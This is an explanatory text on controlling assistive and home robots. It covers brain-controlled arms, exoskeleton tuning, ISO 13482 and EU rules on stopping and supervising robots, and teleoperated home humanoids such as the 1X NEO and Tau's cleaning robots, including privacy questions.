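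Over the 12 days, he attempted 11 kinds of task, including drinking, opening doors, wiping surfaces and positioning a tablet to photograph an aquarium. The software needed retraining about twice a day, usually because a sleeve had slipped or its contact with the skin had changed, and a researcher decided when to retrain it. He could control the robot at home, but the trial does not yet show that he could live with it without technical help.

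Brain signals can replace muscle signals when someone has no usable movement. *Sampling representational plasticity of simple imagined movements across days enables long-term neuroprosthetic control* (Natraj and colleagues, 2025) describes a paralysed man with electrodes on the surface of his brain who controlled a robot arm for seven months without major recalibration. Earlier systems often worked for only a few days before the signals drifted too far. *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (Lee and colleagues, 2025) used EEG, which needs no surgery but gives a much noisier signal. The software used the blended control described above to help the user steer the arm to blocks and set them down in the right places. A participant with paralysis could do this task with the software's help but not without it.

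### What it means to enhance a user

Engineers often say that such devices enhance their users. In the plainest sense, this means that a device helps a person achieve their own goals with less effort, more speed or more precision, or achieve goals they could not achieve without it. The device may restore an ability that most people have, as when a paralysed man drinks by himself, or add to an ability the user already has, as when a healthy walker climbs a hill more easily. In both cases, the comparison is with the same person without the device, so engineers who claim enhancement should report what that person could do before.

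A robot can do more for someone without giving them more control. In automatic mode, the arm fetched an object after one click, which extended the user's reach but gave them little say in how the arm moved. Some people would hardly mind. One participant in the feeding study said, "Sometimes I wanna eat by myself and be by myself." He wanted independence from caregivers, not necessarily from machines, so a fully autonomous robot could give him that. Another participant wanted a robot that he could set up and run alone. A system that needs a technician in the morning would not meet his standard, even if it performs well for the rest of the day, because he would still depend on another person.

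### Exoskeletons that help people walk

An exoskeleton is a wearable frame or garment that applies forces to the wearer's joints. A healthy wearer walks as usual without steering it, and the exoskeleton has to push at the right moment in every step. To do this, it detects the phase of the step, applies a torque (a turning force), and adapts its timing and strength to the wearer.

Many controllers estimate the phase of a stride by dividing the time since the heel touched the ground by the duration of recent strides. If a stride takes 1.1 seconds, the leg is halfway through it after 0.55 seconds, roughly when the calf muscles push off. An ankle exoskeleton therefore builds up torque until about that point and releases it before the foot leaves the ground. If the wearer speeds up and strides shorten to 1.0 second, a controller still using 1.1 seconds will apply peak torque at 55% of the stride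 instead of 50%, and the wearer may have to work against the late push.

The best torque pattern differs from person to person. Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Human-in-the-loop optimization of exoskeleton assistance during walking*, tuned an exoskeleton on one ankle to reduce the energy each wearer used. The wearer walked on a treadmill with a mask that measured the oxygen they breathed in and the carbon dioxide they breathed out. A computer tried a batch of torque patterns, estimated how much energy the wearer used with each, and generated a new batch close to the best ones. After about an hour, the 11 participants used 24% less energy on average than when they wore the same exoskeleton while it applied no torque.

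That comparison overstates the device's benefit, because an exoskeleton without torque only adds weight to the leg. Ordinary shoes are a more useful baseline, and Slade and colleagues (2022) used them in *Personalizing exoskeleton assistance while walking in the real world*. They also eliminated the need for the mask. Using data from earlier laboratory tests that linked people's ankle movements to their energy use, they trained software to tell from the movements alone which of two torque patterns was better. This method found good settings four times faster than breath measurements did. After an hour of ordinary walking in public, participants chose to walk 9% faster and used 17% less energy to cover the same distance than in normal shoes.

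Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Experiment-free exoskeleton assistance via learning in simulation*, also removed the tuning session. They trained a neural network on a simulated body wearing a simulated hip exoskeleton, then installed the network on a real exoskeleton. The device reduced wearers' energy use by 24% in walking, 13% in running and 15% in climbing stairs, and adapted to these activities without anyone selecting a mode. "Experiment-free" refers only to the training, since the researchers still needed volunteers to measure the savings. In the same year, Molinaro and colleagues, in *Task-agnostic exoskeleton control via biological joint moment estimation*, trained a network to estimate the torque that the wearer's own joints produce at each instant. Their controller doesn't depend on the phase of a step, so it can also help with irregular movements such as lunges.

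The wearer has to adapt as well. In *How adaptation, training, and customization contribute to benefits from exoskeleton assistance*, Poggensee and Collins (2021) found that practice accounted for about half of the energy saving and individual tuning for about a quarter. Tests on beginners can therefore underestimate an exoskeleton's eventual benefit, while tests on experienced volunteers can overestimate the benefit a buyer will notice on the first day.

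The wearer of these devices decides where and how fast to walk, while the exoskeleton controls a few details of each push. Control works differently when the wearer's legs are paralysed, because there is no natural step to detect. In the ReWalk, a commercial exoskeleton for people with spinal cord injuries, the wearer leans forward to start a step and uses crutches for balance while motors move the legs. The wearer still decides when to take each step, but a fall would be much more serious than a badly timed push. This is one reason ISO 13482, the safety standard for service robots, also covers wearable robots.

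### Why soldiers do not wear them

The armed forces have wanted exoskeletons for decades, mainly so that soldiers can carry heavy loads. Gregorczyk and colleagues tested a prototype with nine American soldiers in *Effects of a lower-body exoskeleton device on metabolic cost and gait biomechanics during load carriage* (2010). The soldiers walked on a flat surface with loads of 20, 40 and 55 kg, with and without the device. When they wore it, they consumed 60% more oxygen per kilogram of body weight, walked in a more bent posture and hit the ground harder with their heels.

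In 2013, US Special Operations Command began work on the Tactical Assault Light Operator Suit (TALOS), a powered suit meant to combine armour, sensors and an exoskeleton. Journalists called it the Iron Man suit. In 2019, the command said that the prototype was not suitable for close combat and that some of its components would be reused elsewhere.

These failures are consistent with the laboratory savings because the devices had different jobs. Slade and colleagues' exoskeleton adds a small push to the leg of someone who already walks well. A load-carrying exoskeleton has to transfer the weight of a heavy pack to the ground through a stiff frame that must also swing with every step. Weight on the lower leg is especially tiring, because a walker uses several times as much energy to carry a kilogram at the foot as at the waist. Armour and batteries that last a whole patrol add more weight.

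Soldiers also move unpredictably. A controller that relies on regular strides works well on a treadmill or pavement, but a soldier may kneel, crawl, jump a ditch and sprint within a minute. A badly timed push that would only be a nuisance in a laboratory can endanger a soldier under fire. Controllers like those developed by Luo and colleagues and by Molinaro and colleagues reduce this problem because they handle several activities without manual switching, but they do not make the hardware lighter.

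The US Army has since tried a much simpler device for a narrower task. Engineers at Vanderbilt University worked with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division on SABER, a light suit without motors for people who lift ammunition and supplies. When the soldier bends down, elastic bands along the back stretch, and they take some of the strain off the back muscles as the soldier straightens up. The suit doesn't increase a soldier's speed or carrying range, but it needs no battery or prediction of the wearer's movements.

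## ISO 13482 and the safe stopping of service robots

ISO 13482, the international safety standard for service robots, requires designers to look first for ways to remove a hazard, so that no sensor, software or warning label is needed to guard against it. The army's SABER suit, for example, has no motor that could push its wearer at the wrong moment. The current edition of the standard is *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (ISO, 2014). ISO (2019) describes ISO 13482 as the first safety standard for service robots, and the standard allows robots to touch people.

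The 2014 edition covers three types of robot. A mobile servant robot travels around to handle objects or exchange information, like the robot that fetches a glass of water. A physical assistant robot adds to a person's abilities and may be strapped on, like an exoskeleton, or held, like a powered walking aid. A person carrier robot transports people. The standard excludes toys, medical devices, flying robots, military and police robots, and anything faster than 20 km/h. How a maker describes a product can therefore matter as much as its mechanics, since the standard covers an exoskeleton sold for lifting boxes but not one sold as a medical device.

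ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them, but Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the American trade association A3, argues in ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* that companies have little choice once customers or regulators demand certification.

### Design first, warnings last

ISO 13482 follows the order of measures in ISO 12100, the general standard for machine safety. The manufacturer first tries to remove a hazard by changing the design, then adds protection against any remaining danger, and finally informs the user. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), a draft of the next edition, has separate clauses for these steps under most hazards, including wrong decisions by the robot's software.

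Suppose a home robot's elbow could crush a child's finger as it bends. The designer could leave a gap wide enough for a finger at every angle, which would protect the child even if the electronics failed, or choose a motor too weak to cause an injury. If the robot has to lift heavy shopping and neither is possible, a pressure-sensitive strip could stop the arm when something touches it. A warning label is the last option because it doesn't protect a child who cannot read.

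The manufacturer must then show that the remaining risk is acceptable for the robot's intended use. In 2014 ISO could give little numerical guidance on this, because there were no complete, internationally recognised data on how hard a robot can hit someone without causing pain or injury.

### Protective stops and emergency stops

The robot's own safety system triggers a protective stop, for example when a scanner detects someone too close. The robot can resume work once the person has moved away. A person triggers an emergency stop, usually by pressing a red button. This overrides everything the robot is doing, and the robot stays still until someone deliberately resets the button. The reset permits a restart but must not cause one.

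An emergency stop is a poor substitute for a protective stop because it requires someone to notice the danger and reach the button. If that takes two seconds, a robot moving at a walking pace of 1.4 metres per second travels 2.8 metres before the button is pressed. Someone pinned under the robot may not be able to reach the button.

Either kind of stop can work in different ways. ISO 13482 refers to a standard for the electrical equipment of machines, IEC 60204-1, which has three stop categories:

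| Category | What happens to the motors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | They lose power at once | The robot coasts to a halt or its mechanical brakes close |
| 1 | They bring the robot to a controlled stop, then lose power | The robot halts, lowers its arm and switches its motors off |
| 2 | They bring the robot to a controlled stop and keep their power | The robot waits with a tray held level |

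An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1, so that the motors end up without power. A protective stop can also be category 2 if the risk assessment supports it.

Cutting the power at once does not depend on the software that may have caused the problem. But a robot without power can still slide down a slope, as the armed SWORDS robot did in a test, and a raised arm without brakes will drop. A controlled stop avoids such accidents, but only while the battery, motors and controller all work. Many factory arms have spring-loaded brakes that close when the power goes off, so they can hold their position after either kind of stop.

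### How hard a moving robot hits

If a robot doesn't stop in time, the harm depends partly on its kinetic energy, $E = \tfrac{1}{2}mv^2$, where $m$ is its mass and $v$ its speed. For a 30 kg robot at walking pace and at a slow crawl, this gives

$$E_{1.4} = \tfrac{1}{2}\times 30 \times 1.4^2 \approx 29\ \text{J}, \qquad E_{0.3} = \tfrac{1}{2}\times 30 \times 0.3^2 \approx 1.4\ \text{J}$$

The slower robot moves at about a fifth of the faster one's speed but has about a twentieth of its kinetic energy. A one-kilogram bag of sugar would have to fall three metres to gain as much energy as the faster robot, and 14 centimetres to gain as much as the slower one.

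The same energy does more damage when the robot stops over a shorter distance. Suppose the robot traps someone against a wall, and its covering and the person's body compress by a total of one centimetre. The average force is the energy divided by that distance, or about 2,900 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kg. With five centimetres of compression, the force falls to about 590 newtons, which is why the 1X NEO, a humanoid home robot, has a soft body. Slowing the robot to 0.3 metres per second helps more than padding in this example, because it keeps the average force to about 135 newtons even with only one centimetre of compression.

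The calculation leaves out sharp edges, which concentrate the force on a small area, and motors that keep pushing after the impact. Either can make a slow robot dangerous, so low speed has to be combined with rounded shapes and a limit on force.

### How much room a robot needs to stop

A robot can avoid hitting people by stopping before they reach it. The usual method for calculating the distance this requires comes from industrial robot standards, where it protects workers who share a space with a machine. The method was part of ISO/TS 15066, a separate specification for collaborative robots, until ISO merged that document into its main industrial robot standard, as OEM Magazine's *ISO Publishes New Industrial Robot Safety Standards* (2025) reports.

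The calculation assumes that the person keeps walking towards the robot until it has stopped. In simplified form, the robot must begin to react when the distance between them is

$$S = v_h\,(t_r + t_b) + v_r\,t_r + \frac{v_r^2}{2a}$$

where $v_h$ is the person's speed, $v_r$ the robot's speed, $t_r$ the time the robot takes to detect the person and begin braking, $a$ its deceleration, and $t_b = v_r/a$ the time it spends braking. The three terms are the distance the person walks, the distance the robot travels before it brakes, and its braking distance. The full method adds allowances for sensor errors and for an arm that reaches forward.

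Suppose the person walks at 1.6 metres per second, a standard figure for factories, and the robot reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 2 metres per second squared. Much harder braking could tip it over. A robot whose centre of mass is 80 cm above the middle of a base 40 cm long starts to tip when it brakes at about 2.5 metres per second squared.

| Robot's speed | Person walks | Robot travels before braking | Robot's braking distance | Separation needed |
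|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 m/s | 1.60 m | 0.42 m | 0.49 m | 2.51 m |
| 0.3 m/s | 0.72 m | 0.09 m | 0.02 m | 0.83 m |

The person's movement accounts for most of the distance, and the robot can reduce that part only by stopping sooner. At the higher speed, each extra tenth of a second of reaction time adds 30 cm.

Few homes have 2.5 metres of free space around a moving robot. A robot moving down a hallway at walking pace would have to stop whenever someone came out of a nearby door. ISO 13482 therefore allows for an outer zone in which a robot slows down or changes course and an inner zone in which it stops. With the figures above, the robot could cross an empty room at 1.4 metres per second, begin slowing to 0.3 metres per second when a person was about 3.1 metres away, and stop if they came within 0.83 metres. But it could not hand anyone a glass of water without entering the inner zone,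 so safety in tasks like that has to come from limits on speed and force.

The factory figure for walking speed is also doubtful at home. ISO warns in a footnote that such data may not fit elderly people and children, and the 2024 draft repeats the warning. If a child ran towards the faster robot at 3 metres per second, the required separation would rise from 2.5 to 3.9 metres. An older person may walk more slowly than the formula assumes but still be at greater risk, because they find it harder to step aside.

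### Robots that fall when the power goes

Both calculations assume that a stopped robot is safe. This is often false for a robot on two legs, because its motors have to keep correcting its balance. Cutting the power makes a fixed arm safe, but Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* points out that it makes a humanoid fall, which may be worse than the danger that prompted the stop. The article comes from FORT Robotics, which sells robot safety products, but the physics is not in dispute.

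If the 30 kg robot's centre of mass is 80 cm above the floor, a fall releases up to

$$mgh = 30 \times 9.8 \times 0.8 \approx 235\ \text{J}$$

or eight times its kinetic energy at walking pace. It also leaves little time to react. A rigid pole as tall as an adult, released five degrees from vertical, hits the floor in about 1.2 seconds, and a robot whose knees buckle may come down sooner. IEEE Spectrum's *Airbags Could Protect Humanoid Robots From Catastrophic Falls* observes that engineers often keep humanoids tethered when they try anything ambitious.

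A two-legged robot could instead squat or kneel before its power goes off, which would be a category 1 stop, or stand still with its motors running, which would be category 2. Both depend on the balance software and the motors, so neither works if those have failed. Crouching also takes time and floor space, and a robot leaning over someone in bed may have neither. An emergency button for such a robot is therefore hard to design. If the button cuts the power at once, the robot may fall on the person who pressed it. If it starts a controlled crouch, the robot keeps moving after someone has told it to stop. A wheeled base avoids the problem if the robot is heavy enough at the bottom to stand without power, though it cannot climb stairs.

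A study group at the IEEE, a professional association of engineers, identified stability as the main safety concern for humanoids, according to MIT Technology Review. The group found that most robot standards are written for machines that are fixed in place or stable when still (IEEE, 2025).

ISO is writing a standard, ISO 25785-1 (*Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*), for robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. It applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. According to Franklin, the industry could not agree on what a humanoid is, so the committee grouped two-legged, four-legged and self-balancing wheeled robots by what they have in common. In its proposal, ISO explains that existing industrial standards either exclude such robots or do not deal with the risks of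 their movement.

Work on ISO 25785-1 began in May 2025 and by February 2026 involved more than 120 experts from 17 countries. In June 2026 it was at the committee draft stage, when national bodies comment on a text that can still change a great deal. Franklin expects publication around May 2028. For robots outside industry, the draft refers readers to other standards such as ISO 13482, so the finished standard will not cover humanoids built for the home. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements*, which is at the earlier working draft stage, sets out rules common to service and industrial robots and might eventually narrow the gap.

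### The second edition of ISO 13482

ISO has been revising the 2014 standard for several years. *Robotics*, a notice from the British Standards Institution, explains that in 2014 people had little experience of service robots in real use, so the first edition did not distinguish enough between types. It also did not fully reflect which parts manufacturers could buy. A requirement does not protect anyone if no available sensor can meet it, but if the standard required only what the market could already supply, manufacturers would have less reason to develop anything better.

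The 2024 draft extends the standard beyond personal care robots to professional service robots. It drops the clauses on robots that carry people, gives wearable robots their own section, and adds rules on cybersecurity, data protection and robots that use lifts. Cybersecurity affects safe stopping because an intruder who can change a robot's software limits could make it drive too fast to stop in the distance available. The draft excludes cleaning robots and lawn mowers that other standards cover, so most robot vacuums will still fall outside it.

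The new edition was close to completion in mid-2026 but still unpublished. ISO registered the final draft for formal approval in July 2025, and its website still showed the draft in that phase on 14 June 2026. DIN, Germany's standards body, also listed it as a final draft in *Robotics* on 23 June. A catalogue entry for the European version had given 22 March 2026 as the publication date but still showed it as unpublished in April. Searches found no notice of publication since June. ISO's website still listed the 2014 edition as current in June, marked for revision.

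### Whose movements count as normal?

Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, thinks the revision leaves the hardest problem unsolved. In IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), he argues that safety depends on the person as well as the robot, because the robot changes what the person does, and the person changes what the robot perceives and does next.

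For example, a robot might approach an old man with a walking frame at 0.3 metres per second and stop 0.83 metres away. He does not expect it, steps back, and falls, even though the robot kept to the calculation and never touched him. The formula assumes that the robot does not affect how a person walks, which is roughly true of a trained factory worker but not of this man.

Lee accepts that ISO recognises hazards such as unpredictable behaviour and wrong autonomous decisions, but objects that there are no binding criteria, tests or enforcement for hazards that arise from the interaction between person and robot. He rejects limiting robots to simple conditions as a solution, because children, visitors, pets and clutter are normal in a home. He also asks whose gait should be the baseline and whose idea of acceptable risk the standard should adopt. He notes that older adults, often the intended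 users, are not systematically represented in the groups that write the standard.

There is no known reply from the committee, but ISO's documents address part of the criticism. The 2014 edition already requires manufacturers to consider users' different physical conditions and how the robot's unexpected movements could cause harm. The 2024 draft includes a clause on verifying and validating the safety of autonomous decisions. ISO (2020) also published a separate guide to test methods for these robots. However, BSI's *Robotics application of ISO 13482 safety related test methods* explains that the manufacturer chooses the tests and their settings from its own risk assessment, and may decide that other tests are sufficient. If that assessment overlooked people like the man with the walking frame, the manufacturer would not test for the risks they face.

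Lee directs the complaint about enforcement at the wrong body, since ISO writes voluntary standards and only governments can make them binding. No committee could test a robot with every kind of person, but it could require tests with people who use walking frames, move slowly or startle easily, and require testers to record whether these people stumble as well as whether the robot touches them. Including older people in the working groups would be easier still, and they might have raised this case years ago.

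### What the EU Machinery Regulation requires

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, sets binding rules and replaces a 2006 directive. It applies from 20 January 2027 (corrected from 14 January). The 2024 draft of ISO 13482 includes an annex relating its clauses to the regulation. If the Commission lists the European version as a harmonised standard, a manufacturer that follows it can presume that its robot meets the legal requirements those clauses cover.

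The regulation defines autonomous mobile machinery as machines that can move and work safely in a given area without an operator's constant involvement. Where relevant, such a machine must have a supervisory function that gives a remote supervisor information and alerts. Through this function, the supervisor may only start the machine, stop it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state. They may do so only if they can see the area where it moves and works, directly or through cameras, and its protective devices are working. The machine must not operate if the supervisory function is inactive.

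This is a narrow form of supervisory control. The supervisor can prevent further harm but cannot use the function to drive the robot or do its job manually. The last condition also specifies what a robot should do when it loses contact with its supervisor, which the designers of Ukraine's ground robots have to decide for themselves. Stopping is reasonable in a warehouse. In a home, the requirement to see the robot's surroundings raises a privacy problem, because the supervisor could be an employee of the manufacturer watching someone's bedroom.

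The regulation also limits control systems whose behaviour changes as they learn, which it calls "self-evolving". Such a system must not make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times. The manufacturer must make it possible to record data on the software's safety-related decisions and keep the data for a year so that authorities can check them. Neither the machine nor its operator may change the settings of safety functions in ways that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning.

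A delivery robot in an office could therefore learn which corridor is empty after lunch. It could not learn to stop 40 cm from people instead of 83 cm, even if its protective stops made it late and annoyed everyone in the office. These rules make the robot's operating limits legally binding but let it improve within them. If a machine-learning system performs a safety function and can keep changing, an independent body has to assess it before sale. But the regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", so it is less clear how far these rules apply to software that a manufacturer trains and then freezes before delivery.

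It is also uncertain how many home robots the regulation will cover. It excludes household appliances for domestic use that come under the EU's rules for low-voltage or radio equipment. A robot vacuum clearly fits that description. A humanoid that vacuums, carries laundry and opens the front door is harder to classify. If it counts as an appliance, the regulation's rules on supervision and learning will not apply to it.

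## Home robots: the robot vacuum and the 1X NEO

Millions of households leave a robot vacuum to work by itself, often while nobody is at home. iRobot, which also made the PackBot, launched its Roomba in 2002, and the basic design has changed little since. A typical model is a disc about 35 cm across that weighs three or four kilograms and only cleans floors. It is close to executive control on Beer and colleagues' scale, since the owner chooses when and where to clean and the robot does the rest.

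### Why a vacuum can work alone

The front of the disc is a bumper on springs. When it touches a chair leg, it moves back a few millimetres and trips a switch. The robot then stops, reverses, turns and sets off again. Infrared lights under the front edge shine at the floor, and detectors measure the reflection. At the top of a staircase the reflection disappears, so the robot backs away. Switches in the wheels stop the motors if someone picks the robot up.

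These sensors are crude. A black rug can reflect so little light that the robot treats it as a drop. But the sensors are good enough for a slow machine. If the robot moves at 30 cm per second, takes 0.05 seconds to react and brakes at 1 metre per second squared, it travels 1.5 cm before braking and 4.5 cm while braking. A drop sensor 10 cm ahead of the wheels therefore leaves 4 cm to spare.

The job is just as forgiving. Many early models had no map and wandered around the room, bouncing off whatever they hit. If a robot wanders evenly over a floor, the share it has cleaned is roughly

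$$1 - e^{-k}$$

where $k$ is the area it has swept, counting repeats, divided by the area of the floor. A robot with a 17 cm brush moving at 30 cm per second sweeps an area equal to a 20 m² room in about six and a half minutes. After 20 minutes $k$ is about 3, and the robot has cleaned 95% of the floor. It will probably reach most of the rest tomorrow. Few household chores tolerate errors like this, and nobody would keep a robot that put away 95% of the glasses and dropped the others.

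Newer vacuums build a map with lidar or a camera, and the owner can draw no-go zones on it in an app, for example around the dog's bowl. The robot then plans its route around them. These zones are about the simplest kind of operating limit, because they restrict only where the robot may go. They still work only when the robot can locate itself. If someone carries it to another room and it loses its place on the map, the zones give no protection until it finds its position again.

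When a robot vacuum fails, it has usually got stuck under the sofa or tangled in a cable, leaving half the floor dirty. The worst common accident is that it drives through dog feces and spreads them around the house. Owners can leave it unsupervised, even though its model of the room is poor, because it can do so little damage.

### How NEO's Expert Mode works

The American company 1X opened orders for NEO, a humanoid home robot, on 28 October 2025. Its launch statement, *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025), gives a price of $20,000, or $499 a month. NEO is 168 cm tall, weighs 30 kg and can carry 25 kg. At walking pace it has nearly 190 times the kinetic energy of a 3.5 kg vacuum moving at 30 cm per second, and it can fall over. It also has hands, so it can break a glass, let a sink overflow or leave the front door open by mistake.

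NEO is meant to work by itself on chores it knows. For the others, 1X offers what it calls Expert Mode, in which an employee operates the robot from a distance. According to the Czech technology site SMARTmania and to Fortune (2025), a session works like this:

1. The owner books a time in the app and describes the chore.
2. When the time comes, the owner admits the expert with a spoken command or on a phone. The expert cannot connect without this.
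3. Rings of light where a person's ears would be change colour, and keep that colour for as long as the expert stays connected.
4. The expert, who works in the United States, puts on a virtual-reality (VR) headset and sees the home through two wide-angle cameras in NEO's head. Software blurs people in the picture, and the robot does not enter rooms that the owner has barred, such as a bathroom.
5. The expert does the chore through the robot's body. Unless the owner has refused, 1X uses the session to train the AI model that runs NEO.

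The company has also blocked cooking entirely for now, so an owner cannot allow it even at their own risk.

1X's product page for NEO says that an expert can "remotely supervise" the robot. That suggests supervisory control, but in the sessions journalists have described, the expert controlled the robot's movements, which is teleoperation. The difference matters to a buyer because a supervisor could eventually watch ten robots at once, while a teleoperator can work in only one home at a time.

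The lights are useful because NEO's movements alone do not show a visitor whether a person or a program is controlling it. Scholastic Upfront's *A Robot in Your Kitchen?* describes a NEO in the home of 1X's founder, Bernt Børnich, that shakes a guest's hand at the door and fetches water from the fridge. A guest could easily think such a robot was acting alone. When Tesla showed its Optimus robots serving drinks in October 2024, people were partly controlling them remotely, and Elon Musk did not mention this on stage, according to SMARTmania. The risk is that visitors mistake a person's actions for a robot's, the reverse of the mistake the British principles were written to prevent. A coloured ring prevents this only for those who know what the colour means, so a child or a plumber would need someone to explain it.

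### What NEO does without help

Joanna Stern of the Wall Street Journal ran the best-known early test of NEO in October 2025. The robot took a minute and seven seconds to fetch a bottle of water from a fridge a few steps away, and Notebookcheck reports that opening the fridge door was the main difficulty. It took five minutes to load a few glasses and dishes into a dishwasher, according to DroneXL (2025). Daring Fireball's *Joanna Stern on the 1X Neo, a Humanoid ‘Robot’ Housekeeper* (2025) quotes Stern's account, in which NEO took two minutes to fold a shirt and nearly toppled over while closing the dishwasher. It did better with a vacuum cleaner.

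A person with a VR headset controlled all of this. Merritt (2025), in *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you*, confirms that NEO did none of the tasks autonomously. The times therefore measure how well a skilled human can work through NEO's cameras and hands. They don't measure its software's ability, though a model trained on such sessions would learn from slow, hesitant movements.

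1X claims that from the first day NEO can open the door to guests, fetch things and turn off the lights at night without help. Fetching needed an operator in Stern's test, which doesn't refute the claim because she tried an early robot, but the evidence for the claim comes from the manufacturer. 1X's videos show NEO taking a cup from someone and carrying it to the kitchen, watering a plant and putting dishes away. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* suggests that NEO probably can't do any task longer than about 30 seconds alone.

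Most chores have many steps. Crowe (2025), in *Teleop, not autonomy, is the path for 1X’s NEO humanoid*, lists seven for laundry: emptying pockets, treating stains, sorting, washing, drying, folding and putting the clothes away. He had never seen a humanoid do the whole job. If a robot managed each step 95% of the time, and a failure at any step spoiled the result, it would get only about 70% of loads right.

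In January 2026, 1X presented a model intended to reduce the need for experts. The robot generates a short video of how the task should look and converts it into movements. 1X says the model can attempt tasks nobody has demonstrated to it because it learned from a vast number of internet videos. In the company's demonstrations, NEO irons a shirt and scrubs a plate, but it has trouble pouring. It also needs twelve seconds to compute five seconds of movement. If it computed and moved in turns, a chore with one minute of movement would take nearly three and a half minutes.

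It is unclear how many customers have a NEO, because searches found no count of deliveries. In April, 1X (2026) announced that full-scale production had begun in California and said that it had sold its entire first year's output of more than 10,000 robots in five days. Those sales were reservations with a refundable $200 deposit, so they are better evidence of demand than of how many households have the robot. The first robots off the line went to the company's laboratory and to employees, who tried them at home. 1X planned to deliver to some American customers before the end of 2026 and to other countries from 2027.

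### Who controls NEO during a session

The owner chooses the chore, the time and the rooms, but the employee decides every movement and is therefore the operator. If a wool jumper shrinks in the dryer, the owner cannot tell from the damage whether the employee or the software put it there. A record of whether the employee or the software was controlling the robot at each moment would settle that, and would help to satisfy the British principle that someone should be able to find out who is legally responsible for a robot.

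1X keeps some control after the expert disconnects, because it decides which tasks are blocked, what the software learns and when it changes. Its interests only partly overlap with the owner's. An owner might want the kitchen clean by six. An awkward chore in a cluttered kitchen may be more useful to the company than an easy one, because homes differ so much and it needs examples of what goes wrong. Børnich told Stern, "If we don't have your data, we can't make the product better," and describes the arrangement as a social contract with the first buyers.

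Owners can also operate NEO from anywhere with the app and a VR headset. This gives owners more control, but it does not necessarily give more to the people they live with. A partner, lodger or carer may be alone in the house with a robot that its owner is controlling from an office. Expert Mode relies on the owner's consent, but other people in the room may not have agreed. Anyone there needs to know who is connected to the robot and be able to stop it, even without the app.

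### Privacy and the use of recordings

The obvious objection to Expert Mode is that it lets a stranger look around the owner's home. Blurring obscures the people in the picture, but the expert can still see letters on the table and medicine by the sink. BGR reports that the expert can also hear through NEO's microphones, so blurring doesn't keep conversations private. Barring the expert from a room, such as the bathroom, works better, but NEO then can't clean it on its own either.

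A second objection concerns how the data is used after it is collected. TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* quotes Kathleen McGee, who says prospective users should be very clear about how companies use and share it. 1X says that it doesn't sell the data or build profiles of its users, and that owners can always opt out of helping to improve NEO. The opt-out addresses the objection well for future recordings, but less well for a session already used to train a model, because the model does not store the session as a file that someone could delete.

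Opting out also does not stop other data from leaving the house. In Expert Mode, the expert has to see the kitchen to work in it. Even when NEO works alone, it sometimes sends sensor data to 1X's servers, though 1X says it does not store the data there. Red Hot Cyber finds it unclear who manages the data and how 1X records it. An owner who wants no pictures to leave the house would have to give up Expert Mode and some of the autonomous work, which are most of the reasons to buy NEO.

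The robot vacuum shows how such promises can fail. It can hardly hurt anyone by bumping into them, but its camera can do serious harm. In 2020, development versions of the Roomba J7 photographed testers' homes to train iRobot's software. Contract workers in Venezuela labelled the objects in the pictures, and some of them shared images, including one of a woman on a toilet, in closed social media groups. The testers had agreed to the data collection, but iRobot and the labelling company said that sharing the images broke their contracts.

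Crowe, an editor at The Robot Report, thinks that 1X should stop treating remote operation as a temporary embarrassment. He would sell NEO as a robot that people can operate from miles away to clean homes or help in care facilities, provided that the company discloses when someone is connected and builds in strong privacy safeguards. He cites the entrepreneur Kyle Vogt's observation that people got used to Uber and Airbnb despite early worries about privacy. The comparison is incomplete because, unlike an Uber ride, remote operation of NEO involves filming inside people's homes to train software meant to replace the operator. A company in San Francisco has since tried something close to Crowe's proposal.

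### Tau's rented cleaning robots

Tau Robotics began sending humanoid robots to clean homes in late July 2026, at $30 an hour. *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?* (Frandino, 2026) describes this as a bet that humanoids can cope with cluttered homes where earlier automation struggled. The robots are 1.32 metres tall, weigh about 35 kg and wear Pilates socks for grip, according to Newsit's *Ρομπότ στο Σαν Φρανσίσκο κάνει σκούπισμα, σφουγγάρισμα και το σπίτι «λαμπίκο»*, a Greek report based on Reuters. In August the company had eight robots and was using most of them for development.

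Tau's customers rent the service and never own the robot. KTVU's *Robot house cleaning service is being offered in this Bay Area city* and PYMNTS's *$30 an Hour Buys a Robot Housekeeper in San Francisco* describe Tau's terms, which the table compares with those 1X has announced.

| | 1X NEO | Tau |
|---|---|---|
| Remote operator | For chores NEO does not know | At every visit |
| Faces | Software blurs them | The company records them unblurred |
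| Use of recordings for training | The owner can refuse | Compulsory |
| Limits on the work | No cooking at first; the owner can bar rooms | No ladders, outdoor work, biohazards, medication or cash |
| Supervision at home | The owner admits the expert | An adult must stay for the whole visit |

Tau is unusually frank about the recordings. It says on its website that the video is "not a byproduct of the cleaning. It is the training data." Supervisors, support staff, engineers and outside contractors may have access to it as well as the operator. Each robot costs $50,000 to make, so at the launch price of $30 an hour it would have to clean for nearly 1,700 hours to earn that back, not counting the operator's pay. For now, customers' data may be worth more to Tau than the fee, which would explain why the company insists on recording.

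Tau's accounts of how much its robots do alone are hard to reconcile. Chief executive Alexander Koch told KTVU that a human and AI control each robot jointly. Attack of the Fanboy's *How Much Does Tau Robotics' Home Cleaning Robot Cost?* reports that he told CBS News the robots do not know how to walk upstairs or where to vacuum without direction, which mostly comes from people. A customer who filmed her visit said the robot was operated entirely remotely. By November, co-founder Cornelia Weinzierl said the robot could vacuum and mop without human help. The software may have improved since August. Koch and Weinzierl may also mean different things by vacuuming, because a robot can push a vacuum cleaner by itself while a person decides which part of the floor comes next. Splitting the task as Beer and colleagues recommend would show whether the robot plans as well as acts.

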